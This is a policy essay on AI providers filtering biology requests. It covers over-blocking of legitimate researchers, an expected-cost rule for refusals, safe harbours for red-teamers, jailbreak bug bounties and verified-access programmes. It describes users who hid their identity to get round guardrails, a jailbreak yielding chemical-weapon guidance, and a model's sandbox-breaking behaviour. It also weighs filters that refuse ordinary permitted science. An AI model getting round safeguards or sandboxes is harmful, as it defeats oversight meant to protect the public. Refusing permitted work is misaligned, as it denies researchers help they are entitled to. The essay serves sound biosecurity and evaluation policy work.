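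Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek news article. Researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature to learn how a virus causes disease and how to treat it, and this does not mean they are designing a more dangerous one.

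Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments on viruses, replied that the critics had overlooked the concealment. In *Anthropic Park 2*, he points out that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identity and get round guardrails, which he does not expect of conscientious scientists. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but notes that scientists may have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the US and Europe.

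The sceptics have the stronger argument about location. Anyone in an unsupported region has to hide where they are to use Claude at all, so hiding it is weak evidence of what they want it for. Hiding the content of the research is more suspicious, but the toxin researcher kept the descriptions vague in progress reports, and may have been hiding the details from the reports' readers rather than from Anthropic.

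Wain-Hobson also quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who said that every example he had seen in Anthropic's report could have been achieved without AI. Eloit agreed, though, that AI makes such methods available to more people and so increases the risk of misuse. If he is right, the models saved experts time but gave them no new abilities.

Another worry is that a company can decide a line of research is too dangerous and shut it down. Companies have this power partly because governments have left the decision to them. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but noted that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to evaluate their models for biological risks. WDBO, a news station, reported that other experts want governments to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to police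 themselves, and that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the companies' position uncomfortable.

Anthropic has commercial interests on both sides of this question. It has built its own biology laboratory, and its head of life sciences calls the field one of its largest areas of investment, so it loses business it wants when it blocks biologists. But a report that ordinary filters are inadequate for expert users supports the case for the trusted access programmes the company has begun to offer.

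### When blocking is worth its cost

The argument for broad blocking can be written as a comparison of expected costs. The following rule and its figures are an illustration and do not come from any provider. A provider should block a request when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × (B + D)

Here p is the chance that the user means harm, c is the chance that a refusal would prevent the harm, and H is the size of the harm. B is the ordinary benefit an honest user loses, such as time saved on an experiment. D is the defensive value lost, for example when a weakness in a safeguard goes undiscovered. The left side is the harm the provider can expect to prevent by refusing, and the right side is the expected loss to honest users and the public.

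Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and blocking an honest request costs $10,000 in total. If refusing a malicious user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an attack, each such refusal is worth $1 billion on average. The provider should then block whenever p, the chance that the requester is malicious, exceeds about 1 in 100,000, even if that means turning away almost 100,000 honest people to refuse one malicious user. The table gives the threshold for this case and three others.

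| Chance that a refusal prevents the harm (c) | Value lost per honest request (B + D) | Block when p is above about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.00001 | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | $1 million | 1 in 11 |

The case for broad blocking is strongest when D is close to zero. A chemist who wants to save an afternoon loses only a limited benefit from a refusal, and loses less if a fallback gives her the weaker model's answer. Against a possible loss of $1 trillion, even a tiny p then justifies the block. The rule gives less support to blocking questions about blood tests or textbook biology, because withholding those answers would hardly ever prevent an attack, so c and the left side are both almost zero. Fable 5's launch filter blocked many such questions because it could not yet separate them from dangerous ones, and the August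 update mostly unblocked questions of this kind.

Most people on both sides accept that H could be enormous, so they disagree mainly about the other quantities. Supporters of blocking can cite Anthropic's cases as evidence that p is not negligible and that a polite, technical request does not lower it much. Sceptics see the same cases as ordinary science. The sweep that found 35 research efforts does not settle the question, because 35 is a count rather than a share of all biology requests, and most of the efforts were civilian.

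The value of c is just as uncertain. It is small even for a determined attacker, who also needs materials and laboratory skill and may fail whatever a model tells him. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities he could not find anywhere else, which would make c larger. Eloit's doubt and the chikungunya platform's use of a competitor's model suggest a smaller c. Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. If refusals only send people to another model, c falls and the threshold rises.

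For misuse researchers, the most important consideration is how much is lost when a model refuses legitimate research. Supporters of broad blocking can argue that refusing outsiders loses little, because developers test their own models with the safeguards removed and government institutes have separate access. But outside testing has some value, and the Fable 5 filters interfered with it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators who tested Fable 5 through one of Anthropic's own applications had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

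D can also grow with the size of the catastrophe. If a study leads a developer to fix a weakness and this lowers the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by one in a million, the study is worth $1 million. Call that reduction in probability d, so that D equals d × H. When the ordinary benefit B is small by comparison, H appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out, leaving

p × c > (1 − p) × d

With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1 in 1,000, the provider should answer a request if doing so would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 100 million. If the study needs 50 requests that contribute equally, answering each one lowers the chance by 1 in 50 million, so the provider should answer them. If it needs 1,000, answering each one lowers the chance by 1 in a billion, so the provider should refuse. A larger possible pandemic would not change either result, because it would raise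 the value of the defensive work as much as the danger of answering.

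## The case for a protected right to test

When a provider refuses a tester's request, it loses whatever the test would have found. Longpre and colleagues argue that this loss is large because outsiders keep finding flaws in released models that the developers' staff missed. By early 2024, for example, outsiders had shown that some safeguards failed when a request came in a less common language, and that customers could undo a model's safety training through the developer's customisation service. They therefore propose a safe harbour, a promise by providers not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules.

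Companies write their terms to stop abuse, but those terms can deter honest testers more than abusers. A university researcher who loses her account may also be unable to do her other work, while an abuser can come back under another name, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did within days.

Some companies run access programmes for researchers or invite outsiders to test their models. Longpre and colleagues do not consider this independent, because a company that picks its own testers can favour people who share its outlook and turn away its critics. They report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants to its programme, and that people without contacts might never get a reply.

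### The survey of seven developers

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the policies fully protected outside safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised legal protection for security research, which covers problems such as unauthorized access to other users' accounts. A researcher who got a model to explain how to make a weapon would not have qualified. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

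Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. The survey found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

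These findings date from 2024, and Anthropic has since introduced appeals, but rules still differ widely between companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) suggests that these differences may cause researchers the most difficulty. That review covers researchers in general, including psychologists whose experiments involve deception.

### The evidence that researchers hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid useful research because they fear the consequences. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the example they do give, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work.

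They also report that many researchers wait for someone else to try a kind of test first, then do only what that person did without being penalized. Others share serious flaws only with close contacts because they do not know what they may publish. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test. Much of the testing has been on Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model that researchers can run on their own computers without risking an account suspension.

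Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these informal accounts leave out anyone the risks deterred completely, so the accounts may understate the problem. The accounts also come from people who wanted the rules changed.

A March 2024 open letter called for legal and account protection, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024), a submission to the US Copyright Office, cited the number of signatures as evidence of a broad chilling effect. The signatures show that many people shared the concern, but not how many studies they had abandoned or whether any of those studies were about biology.

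### How the two protections would work

The legal protection builds on a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which a company publishes which systems researchers may test and how to report flaws. A researcher could then try to make the model produce content that the usage policy forbids. If she succeeded, she would have to report the flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She would also have to avoid disrupting the service or using other people's data.

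In return, the company would promise not to sue her under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The company would also waive any of its terms that forbade the test. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

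Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. The protection would cover only civil lawsuits, because a company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges.

It would also leave the company free to close her account, so Longpre and colleagues add a technical safe harbour. In one version, outside bodies such as universities and nonprofits would approve researchers in advance. Each body would receive its own access keys, pass them to researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

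In the other version, the company reviews a researcher's account after flagging it. The researcher registers her project beforehand, giving her institution, her access key, her timetable and the forbidden topics she expects to raise. If the company flags her account, it looks for her registration and can suspend her if there is none. Otherwise, it checks whether it recognises her institution, whether her requests match the plan, and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. If it still has doubts, it can suspend her and contact her institution. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within about 30 days.

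Under a protected right to test, a doctoral student could register a plan to test, from March to May, whether a model answers dangerous biology requests disguised as homework. She would not lose her account if the provider flagged those requests in April. If she started asking where to buy laboratory equipment, her requests would no longer match the plan and she could lose the protection.

### The precedent in computer security

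The proposal adapts an arrangement that took decades to develop in computer security, where companies had threatened or sued researchers who exposed flaws in their products. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Many companies also publish safe harbours, and HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting flaws, offers them a standard text. Its *Safe Harbor* excludes research done for extortion and refers disputes about good faith to common practice in the field.

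Security researchers can also report flaws to a neutral body. The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has taken reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, gives them time to fix the flaw, and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can keep the finding secret.

The protections do not automatically extend to AI, because most define research by its connection to security. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a computer. But a chatbot can give a stranger advice on strengthening a pathogen without anyone breaking into a system. A tester could argue that a failed safeguard is a vulnerability, but the company or a court would have to agree.

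### The copyright exemption request

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201. Security researchers already had one when Jonathan Weiss asked in 2023 for another that would let researchers bypass safeguards on AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, including several who co-wrote the safe harbour paper, asked the Office to broaden his proposal to cover research on other harmful outputs.

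Opponents included an association of app developers and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the exemption was far too broad, since disc players also contain AI, and that its supporters had not identified any technical lock that the research needed to bypass. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, however, supported enabling the research. A Justice Department unit and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the research's value.

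The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the request for an exemption in October 2024. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) called the research socially important but concluded that section 1201 was not impeding it. The obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms, including their terms of service, which a copyright exemption could not change.

The Office considered each technique separately. Most district courts had held that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. A limit on how often a user may send requests does not control access to a copyrighted work, and a researcher who slows down to stay within the limit is complying with it. Jailbreak prompts may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but as far as the Office could tell, the system processes them like any other prompt.

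The supporters' request therefore failed, but the Office's opinion was still useful to them. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the clarification that common testing techniques do not violate section 1201. The Office added that it was not approving the conduct, and its finding does not protect anyone from claims for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

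The Office also questioned the evidence of chilling effects. It found that the safe harbour paper gave no specific example of a study that section 1201 had stopped. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished his project. Many other researchers had tested commercial models without reported trouble.

One case shows that the threat of suspension can limit research. Deng and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment and ran only a small test on it, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. The case supports the technical safe harbour more than the legal one, since the researchers were worried about losing access and did not mention a lawsuit.

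### What companies and researchers have done since

Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) updated the findings for policymakers in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They found that seven companies' policies had changed only a little by February 2025 and that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection, although Anthropic had started paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests. They urged governments to require safe harbours if companies would not adopt them, and pointed out that EU law already protects independent research on social media platforms.

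Longpre and colleagues quote a requirement in the EU's AI Act that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing" to the EU. A developer can describe its tests without giving access to researchers it did not choose.

Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. In 2025 more than 30 researchers, again led by Longpre, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models. According to MIT News, the proposal has three measures: a standard report form, channels at the large companies for outside researchers, and a way to share reports between developers. Sharing reports is especially important for jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards may also get past another's.

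A working version followed on 1 July 2026, when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). FLARE-AI is an open-source tool meant to deliver a single report to everyone who needs it. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. The tool can help testers reach the right people, but it doesn't give them permission to run the test.

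In January 2026, HackerOne announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt to authorise testing and promise researchers legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it extends to AI safety and other unintended behaviour, so it could cover tests that don't involve breaking into a system. But it protects a researcher only if the company whose model she is testing has adopted it. OpenAI's usage policy still bans "unsolicited safety testing", which is hard to reconcile with an open invitation to test.

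### Bug bounties for dangerous biology

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a red-teamer who studies biological misuse, these bounties are the closest thing to an official route for testing.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a researcher must first be accepted into a company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades her submission against criteria she cannot see. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's participants need express consent to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme, even after the company has fixed it.

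A bounty's confidentiality terms protect the public while a jailbreak still works, but afterwards they mainly protect the company. A researcher who finds that a filter often fails may be unable to publish the failure rate or warn a government. She may also be unsure whether she can tell another developer that the same prompt works on its model. A bounty can help the company repair its filter, but these restrictions make it a poor basis for a published risk assessment.

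Bounties also tend to run for only a month or two and cover a particular product or type of attack. A researcher who finds something outside those limits has no safe place to report it. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the secrecy and to the lack of recourse for people whose submissions OpenAI rejects. One said the work matched their interests but the agreement was "a lot to ask".

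Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. Both therefore know the process firsthand and have a reason to want it improved.

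Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that looser conditions are possible. The company set it up after the US government restricted access to the model. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same openness for biology, except that the harmful answers and full prompts would stay secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix.

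### What the protections would change in biology

Under a safe harbour, the company would promise not to punish researchers for asking dangerous questions, but its filter could still block every attempt. How much the safe harbour helps them therefore depends on what they are trying to measure.

The doctoral student gains the most from a protected right to test, since her main risk is losing her account halfway through. The group with 300 virology questions and the researcher running an uplift trial gain much less, because they would keep their accounts but still not get the answers they need. Both need the provider to loosen the filter or supply a version of the model without it.

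Longpre and colleagues at one point describe the technical safe harbour as protection from "moderation or suspension", and moderation could include filtering a model's answers. The commitment they draft for companies is narrower. Companies would promise not to penalise accounts and to offer a research access programme with independent review, but they would not promise unfiltered answers.

The policy analyst is unlikely to be sued for asking about a historical attack. Account protection would help her if repeated blocks led to a warning, but she would still not have an answer.

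A successful test creates a different problem, because the doctoral student who gets past the filter may then have, on her laptop, usable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. In computer security, a patch usually makes the published details of a flaw much less dangerous. In biology, the company can block the prompt that produced the instructions, but the instructions will work just as well after a 90-day disclosure period.

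The usual disclosure deadline suits a jailbreak method better than the answers it produces. Under the draft rules, researchers should keep details confidential for longer if releasing them would break the law, but some hazardous biology may be legal to publish. A safe harbour for this field would need its own rules on who may read the outputs, how to store them and when to delete them.

Researchers in the jailbreak studies that the Copyright Office reviewed already took some precautions, shortening or redacting harmful answers or publishing only a few examples. A tester could also stop each answer after the first sentence, which is often enough to show that the model has agreed to help. But she would not learn whether the rest was accurate, which matters because giving confident but wrong instructions is a much less serious failure than giving correct ones.

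Criminal law is another limit. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some places, whatever the purpose, though their main concern is images and video. They want governments to publish clear guidance and, where appropriate, to protect responsible testers by statute.

### Would attackers claim the protection too?

An attacker could call himself a researcher and ask for the same protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person does, which others can check afterwards. To qualify, he would have to obey the law, follow the disclosure rules and report the weaknesses he found. If he kept a working jailbreak for himself, he would lose the protection.

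A company gives up almost no deterrence by promising not to sue honest testers. Someone who plans to release a pathogen is already risking prison, so the threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract is unlikely to stop them.

This reply is weaker for the account protection, because an attacker may need only one good answer from the model, and he may have it before a reviewer finds that he has broken the rules. The filter would still be on, but he would get more attempts to get past it before losing his account.

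Suppose each disguised request from an attacker has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the company's filter. If the company suspends the attacker after 100 requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If a pending review delays the suspension until the attacker has sent 2,000, the chance rises to about 86%. But an honest tester might need to send the same 2,000 requests to measure the filter's failure rate.

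Registration reduces this risk because the draft procedure would give unregistered users no extra attempts. To get them, an attacker would need the backing of a recognised institution and a plan that matched his requests. That would exclude many lone attackers, but perhaps not someone like the user in Anthropic's September report, a working scientist with a real employer. An institution might have vouched for such a person in good faith.

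Longpre and colleagues concede that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study. For most flaws, such as biased answers, a company can let a test continue and review it later, because a mistake does limited damage. For requests about biological weapons, approval before testing is safer. Longpre and colleagues would give that decision to universities and other outside bodies, since a company that approves its own testers can also keep out its critics.

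## The case for verified access

Under verified access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both call trusted access, a user proves who she is and what she works on, and the provider loosens its filter for her. Both companies already approve some users in advance, but they make the decisions themselves, and they designed their programmes for biologists and computer security staff, not for misuse researchers.

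The same biology question can be safe from one person and dangerous from another, as supporters of broad blocking also recognise. A filter that checks only the words cannot tell the two people apart, but a provider that also knows who is asking can treat them differently. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) models its approach on anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks establish who their customers are and then watch for suspicious behaviour. Both steps are necessary, because a verified user may drift into misuse later, and monitoring can show who was responsible only if the provider knows who holds the account. SecureBio's BioTIER applies a similar idea to testing, with a middle tier of questions that a model should answer only for verified users.

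### How good the check has to be

A check is useful if it admits a much larger share of honest applicants than of malicious ones. Its effect is a multiplication:

odds of harm after the check = odds before × (share of malicious applicants admitted ÷ share of honest applicants admitted)

In the earlier illustration, a provider should block once more than about 1 in 100,000 of the people asking mean harm. If exactly 1 in 100,000 applicants means harm, and the check admits 1% of malicious applicants and 80% of honest ones, then about 1 in 8 million of the people admitted means harm. That is far below the threshold, so the provider should answer them.

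The result is different if most honest people don't apply. A determined attacker will fill in a long form, but a biologist who can use another model may not bother. If every attacker applies but only one honest user in 100 does, about 1 in 80,000 of the people admitted means harm, and the provider should keep the filter on. A slow or intrusive application can make a programme less safe as well as less useful.

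For requests worth $1 million each, the threshold in that illustration rose to about 1 in 1,000, so the provider should answer verified users even in the second case. But verification mistakes matter more when the filter for verified users is loose, because an attacker who gets verified can obtain answers that the public version refuses.

### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and computer security, is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows why the company is careful about who gets Mythos. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

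In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, but it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme built with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced the programme in September as the Life Sciences Verification Program. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, and the vendor IntuitionLabs described the life sciences programme as invitation-only. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply.

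Participants get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. A virologist can presumably ask about virology but still cannot ask for help making a weapon. The usual 30-day data retention applies. Anthropic decides who gets in and has not explained how much its government partner takes part in individual decisions. Neither the September announcement nor the page for Mythos 5.2 lists what an applicant must prove, how long a decision takes, or how to appeal a refusal.

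Many scientists may not need the programme. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. But the filter still blocks most biology research tasks, so an evaluator who wants to test the newest model's knowledge of biology would need Mythos.

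### The more detailed rules for computer security

Anthropic has published much more about its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October 2026. The programme is for people who defend computers, so it doesn't help anyone who studies biological misuse, but it shows what detailed rules look like. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its three levels. The last column of the table shows how many trials the safeguards blocked when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each.

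| Level | Who may apply | What it allows | Trials blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Anyone | Code review, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in one's own source code | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems; some individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Also malware analysis, incident investigation and checking whether a flaw is real | 46 of 50 |
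| Red Team Access | Companies' and governments' own red teams; security testing firms | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test, but not deploying ransomware | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Work on high-risk systems, with the fewest blocks | No figure |

The model completed 4 of the 50 trials (8%) under Defense Access and 34 (68%) under Red Team Access, the next level. A researcher measuring its ability to carry out attacks would therefore have gotten very different results depending on her access. An evaluator with verified access has to report which level she used and how many requests the remaining filters stopped, or readers may mistake her account's restrictions for the model's lack of ability.

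To apply, an organisation identifies itself and the person applying, describes its security work, and confirms that it has the required security controls. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promises a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, though reviews for Red Team Access can take a few weeks. Anthropic makes most decisions alone but reviews new applicants for Specialized Access with the US government. By default, Anthropic retains participants' data and has people review conversations that its automated systems flag. The usage policy still applies in full.

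Anthropic also explains why it might reject an organisation. It considers whether the work is defensive, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, and whether someone could pass on the model's abilities or force the organisation to share them. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. But it doesn't describe a way for rejected applicants to appeal, and it may later narrow or withdraw access.

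OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it and applied to Anthropic's programme, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

### OpenAI's requirements for biology

OpenAI says more than Anthropic about what biology applicants must show. They need a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to an organisation, authority to apply on its behalf, and a biology research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI may also ask for further documents. It wants to separate "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people without a legitimate scientific need. OpenAI sets the same conditions on a separate application for trusted access in the life sciences.

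OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower. It offers a less restricted version of the company's services to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. Before granting access, the company looks at how an institution is run, including its biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work and calls its approach conservative.

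These conditions suit university laboratories and drug companies, which have biology departments, safety committees and someone who can sign for the institution, but they barely cover people who study misuse without doing laboratory work.

### Three applicants without a laboratory

The analyst at the policy institute could easily prove her identity and employer, but her purpose is harder to fit into the rules. Anthropic's programme is for life sciences professionals doing research and development, and she does neither. OpenAI asks for biology research that matches the institution's mission. She could argue that assessing a biological threat counts, but a reviewer could reasonably reply that her institute does policy research. Qualifying for the Special Access Program would be even harder, because an institute without a laboratory has no biosafety controls to show.

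Her clients could also be a problem. If Anthropic applied its cyber rules to biology, it would treat an institute that mainly advises defence ministries with extra caution, although those ministries may most need an independent assessment. In any case, she mostly wants help with published history, which a more precise filter would allow without an application.

A hypothetical evaluator runs a nonprofit with three staff and no laboratory. She has 300 questions about virology work, and one of her colleagues has a doctorate in the subject. Her questions are much like those of a working virologist, so safeguards designed for professional research would probably let most of them through. She could also afford the answers. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure text), so 300 answers of about 1,500 words each would cost around $24.

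Whether she would get access depends on how a reviewer interprets "research", because she is studying a model's knowledge of viruses rather than the viruses themselves. OpenAI's rules about purpose could cover her if the nonprofit's stated mission is biosecurity, but would cover her less easily if its mission is testing AI. Even with approval, she would have to ask whether OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing still applied, since permission to do biology research is not an invitation to test the model.

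The third applicant is a freelance red-teamer who wants to know how often Fable's filter misses disguised biology requests. OpenAI's conditions rule her out because she has no organisation to apply on behalf of. Anthropic's September announcement mentioned vetted individuals, but its page for Mythos 5.2 refers to vetted organisations, so her chances there are unclear. Approval would not help her much, since verified access removes part of the filter she is trying to test. She needs an ordinary account and a safe harbour, under which the provider promises not to close it.

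Anthropic's cyber programme is somewhat more open to freelancers. A freelancer with a paid plan can apply for Defense Access, and a record of reporting flaws helps her qualify, but only organisations can get Red Team Access. A biology programme could similarly accept a record of disclosed jailbreaks as evidence of good faith. At present a biology red-teamer would struggle to show such a record, because the companies' bug bounties require participants to keep their findings confidential.

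An uplift trial in which volunteers plan the release of a pathogen is the least likely study to get the access it needs. Even if the organisers were professors of virology with an excellent safety record, Anthropic's programme would keep its safeguards against weapons work switched on. Trusted access in biology covers dual-use science but not the content that some misuse research needs. Anthropic removed the safeguards altogether for its own trials, but neither company offers verified users that option.

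### Small institutions and poorer countries

Rules that rely on contracts and institutional controls favour organisations that already have both. A researcher like the Brazilian academic who complained on OpenAI's user forum can join the Special Access Program only if their university has a service agreement with OpenAI, and individual staff members usually cannot sign one.

Anthropic's biology programme began with US organisations, and its partner is the US government. Its cyber programme takes account of an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. A careful university could fail that test because of its country's laws. The technical requirements can also be a burden. By 15 December 2026, organisations with Defense Access must adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using the simple access keys that many small research groups rely on.

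Supporters can point to signs that access widens over time. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for finding software flaws with Mythos models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The company's life sciences programme moved from invitations to open applications within about two months. Supporters can also argue that a researcher who fails verification is no worse off than under broad blocking, when no outside researcher had access.

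That reply holds only if the public filter stays the same. Once a company has a separate route for professionals, it has less reason to make the public version useful to them, and people who cannot use that route lose out. Fable's handling of biology gives some evidence for both views. Anthropic has reduced its biology blocks twice since June, but it still sends professional research to other models and directs scientists who want more to the verification programme.

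Some of the people affected work on diseases that are rare in richer countries. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a first-person account by a researcher who turned to DeepSeek while designing a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa. The account comes from one person and does not show that a verification programme refused the researcher's application, but it does show that a researcher without access may move to another company's model, where the first provider can no longer see the work.

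Cost is a smaller barrier, at least for recognised laboratories. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, and any researcher can apply. Anthropic also has a discounted plan, but only for groups led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit research institution. In August, biologists could use the credits and the discount only on Opus models, so neither gave them full access.

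### Approval during an outbreak

A week-long check is reasonable for a research project but slow in an epidemic. Under the cyber programme's timetable, an applicant may wait seven business days for a reply, and approved users on outside cloud services get Mythos about five business days later. If cases doubled every five days, there would be about nine times as many after that wait, which is about 16 days including weekends. Anthropic has published no timetable for biology, where it could be faster or slower.

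Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the hantavirus outbreak. AI providers could avoid this by verifying public health staff before an outbreak, since an agency that large would be easy to identify in advance. It is harder to predict which university modellers, hospital scientists or risk analysts will matter when an unfamiliar disease appears.

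A provider could grant those people limited access at once and check the rest later. The cyber programme already does something similar, giving qualifying organisations Defense Access while it reviews their applications for Red Team Access. In biology, temporary access could cover diagnosis, the spread of the disease and treatment, while help with altering the pathogen would require full approval. An analyst asking whether the outbreak could be deliberate would probably need the temporary access more than help with altering the pathogen.

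### When the verified user is the threat

Anyone who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards. Resale is another danger, as the reseller and the shared platform in Anthropic's September cases showed, because a single approved account could give a much larger group the same access.

Under the cyber programme's rules, access keys expire every seven days until the December deadline, so a stolen key soon stops working. Members may use the model only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic approves a separate service for customers. In such a service, the organisation's staff run the model and give customers finished reports, and the customers never send it requests or see its raw answers.

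Dishonest insiders are harder to stop. Biopreparat's scientists would have had real qualifications and a real employer, but that employer was itself the weapons programme. An identity check would have confirmed only that they worked there. If a hostile institution vouches for its staff, the check is worse than useless because it makes the provider less cautious.

Verification still helps after misuse has occurred, because a banned user such as the operator of the chikungunya platform would find it harder to return if every new account required a verified person and institution. *Know Your Scientist* proposes adding two layers of monitoring to the identity check. One screens the model's outputs for dangerous content, and the other looks for suspicious patterns in a user's behaviour over time.

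Monitoring poses a particular problem for misuse researchers because their normal work resembles an attack. An evaluator with 300 virology questions moves quickly from one hazardous topic to the next, which would probably trigger an alarm calibrated to laboratory scientists' requests. The provider could avoid this by comparing her requests with a plan she had registered, as Longpre and colleagues suggest for their safe harbour.

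### Dependence on the company under study

Verification lets a company choose who examines its product. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme, and its rules do not promise that publishing criticism won't count against a member. An evaluator who expects to renew her access has a reason to soften her conclusions, even if nobody at the company has threatened her.

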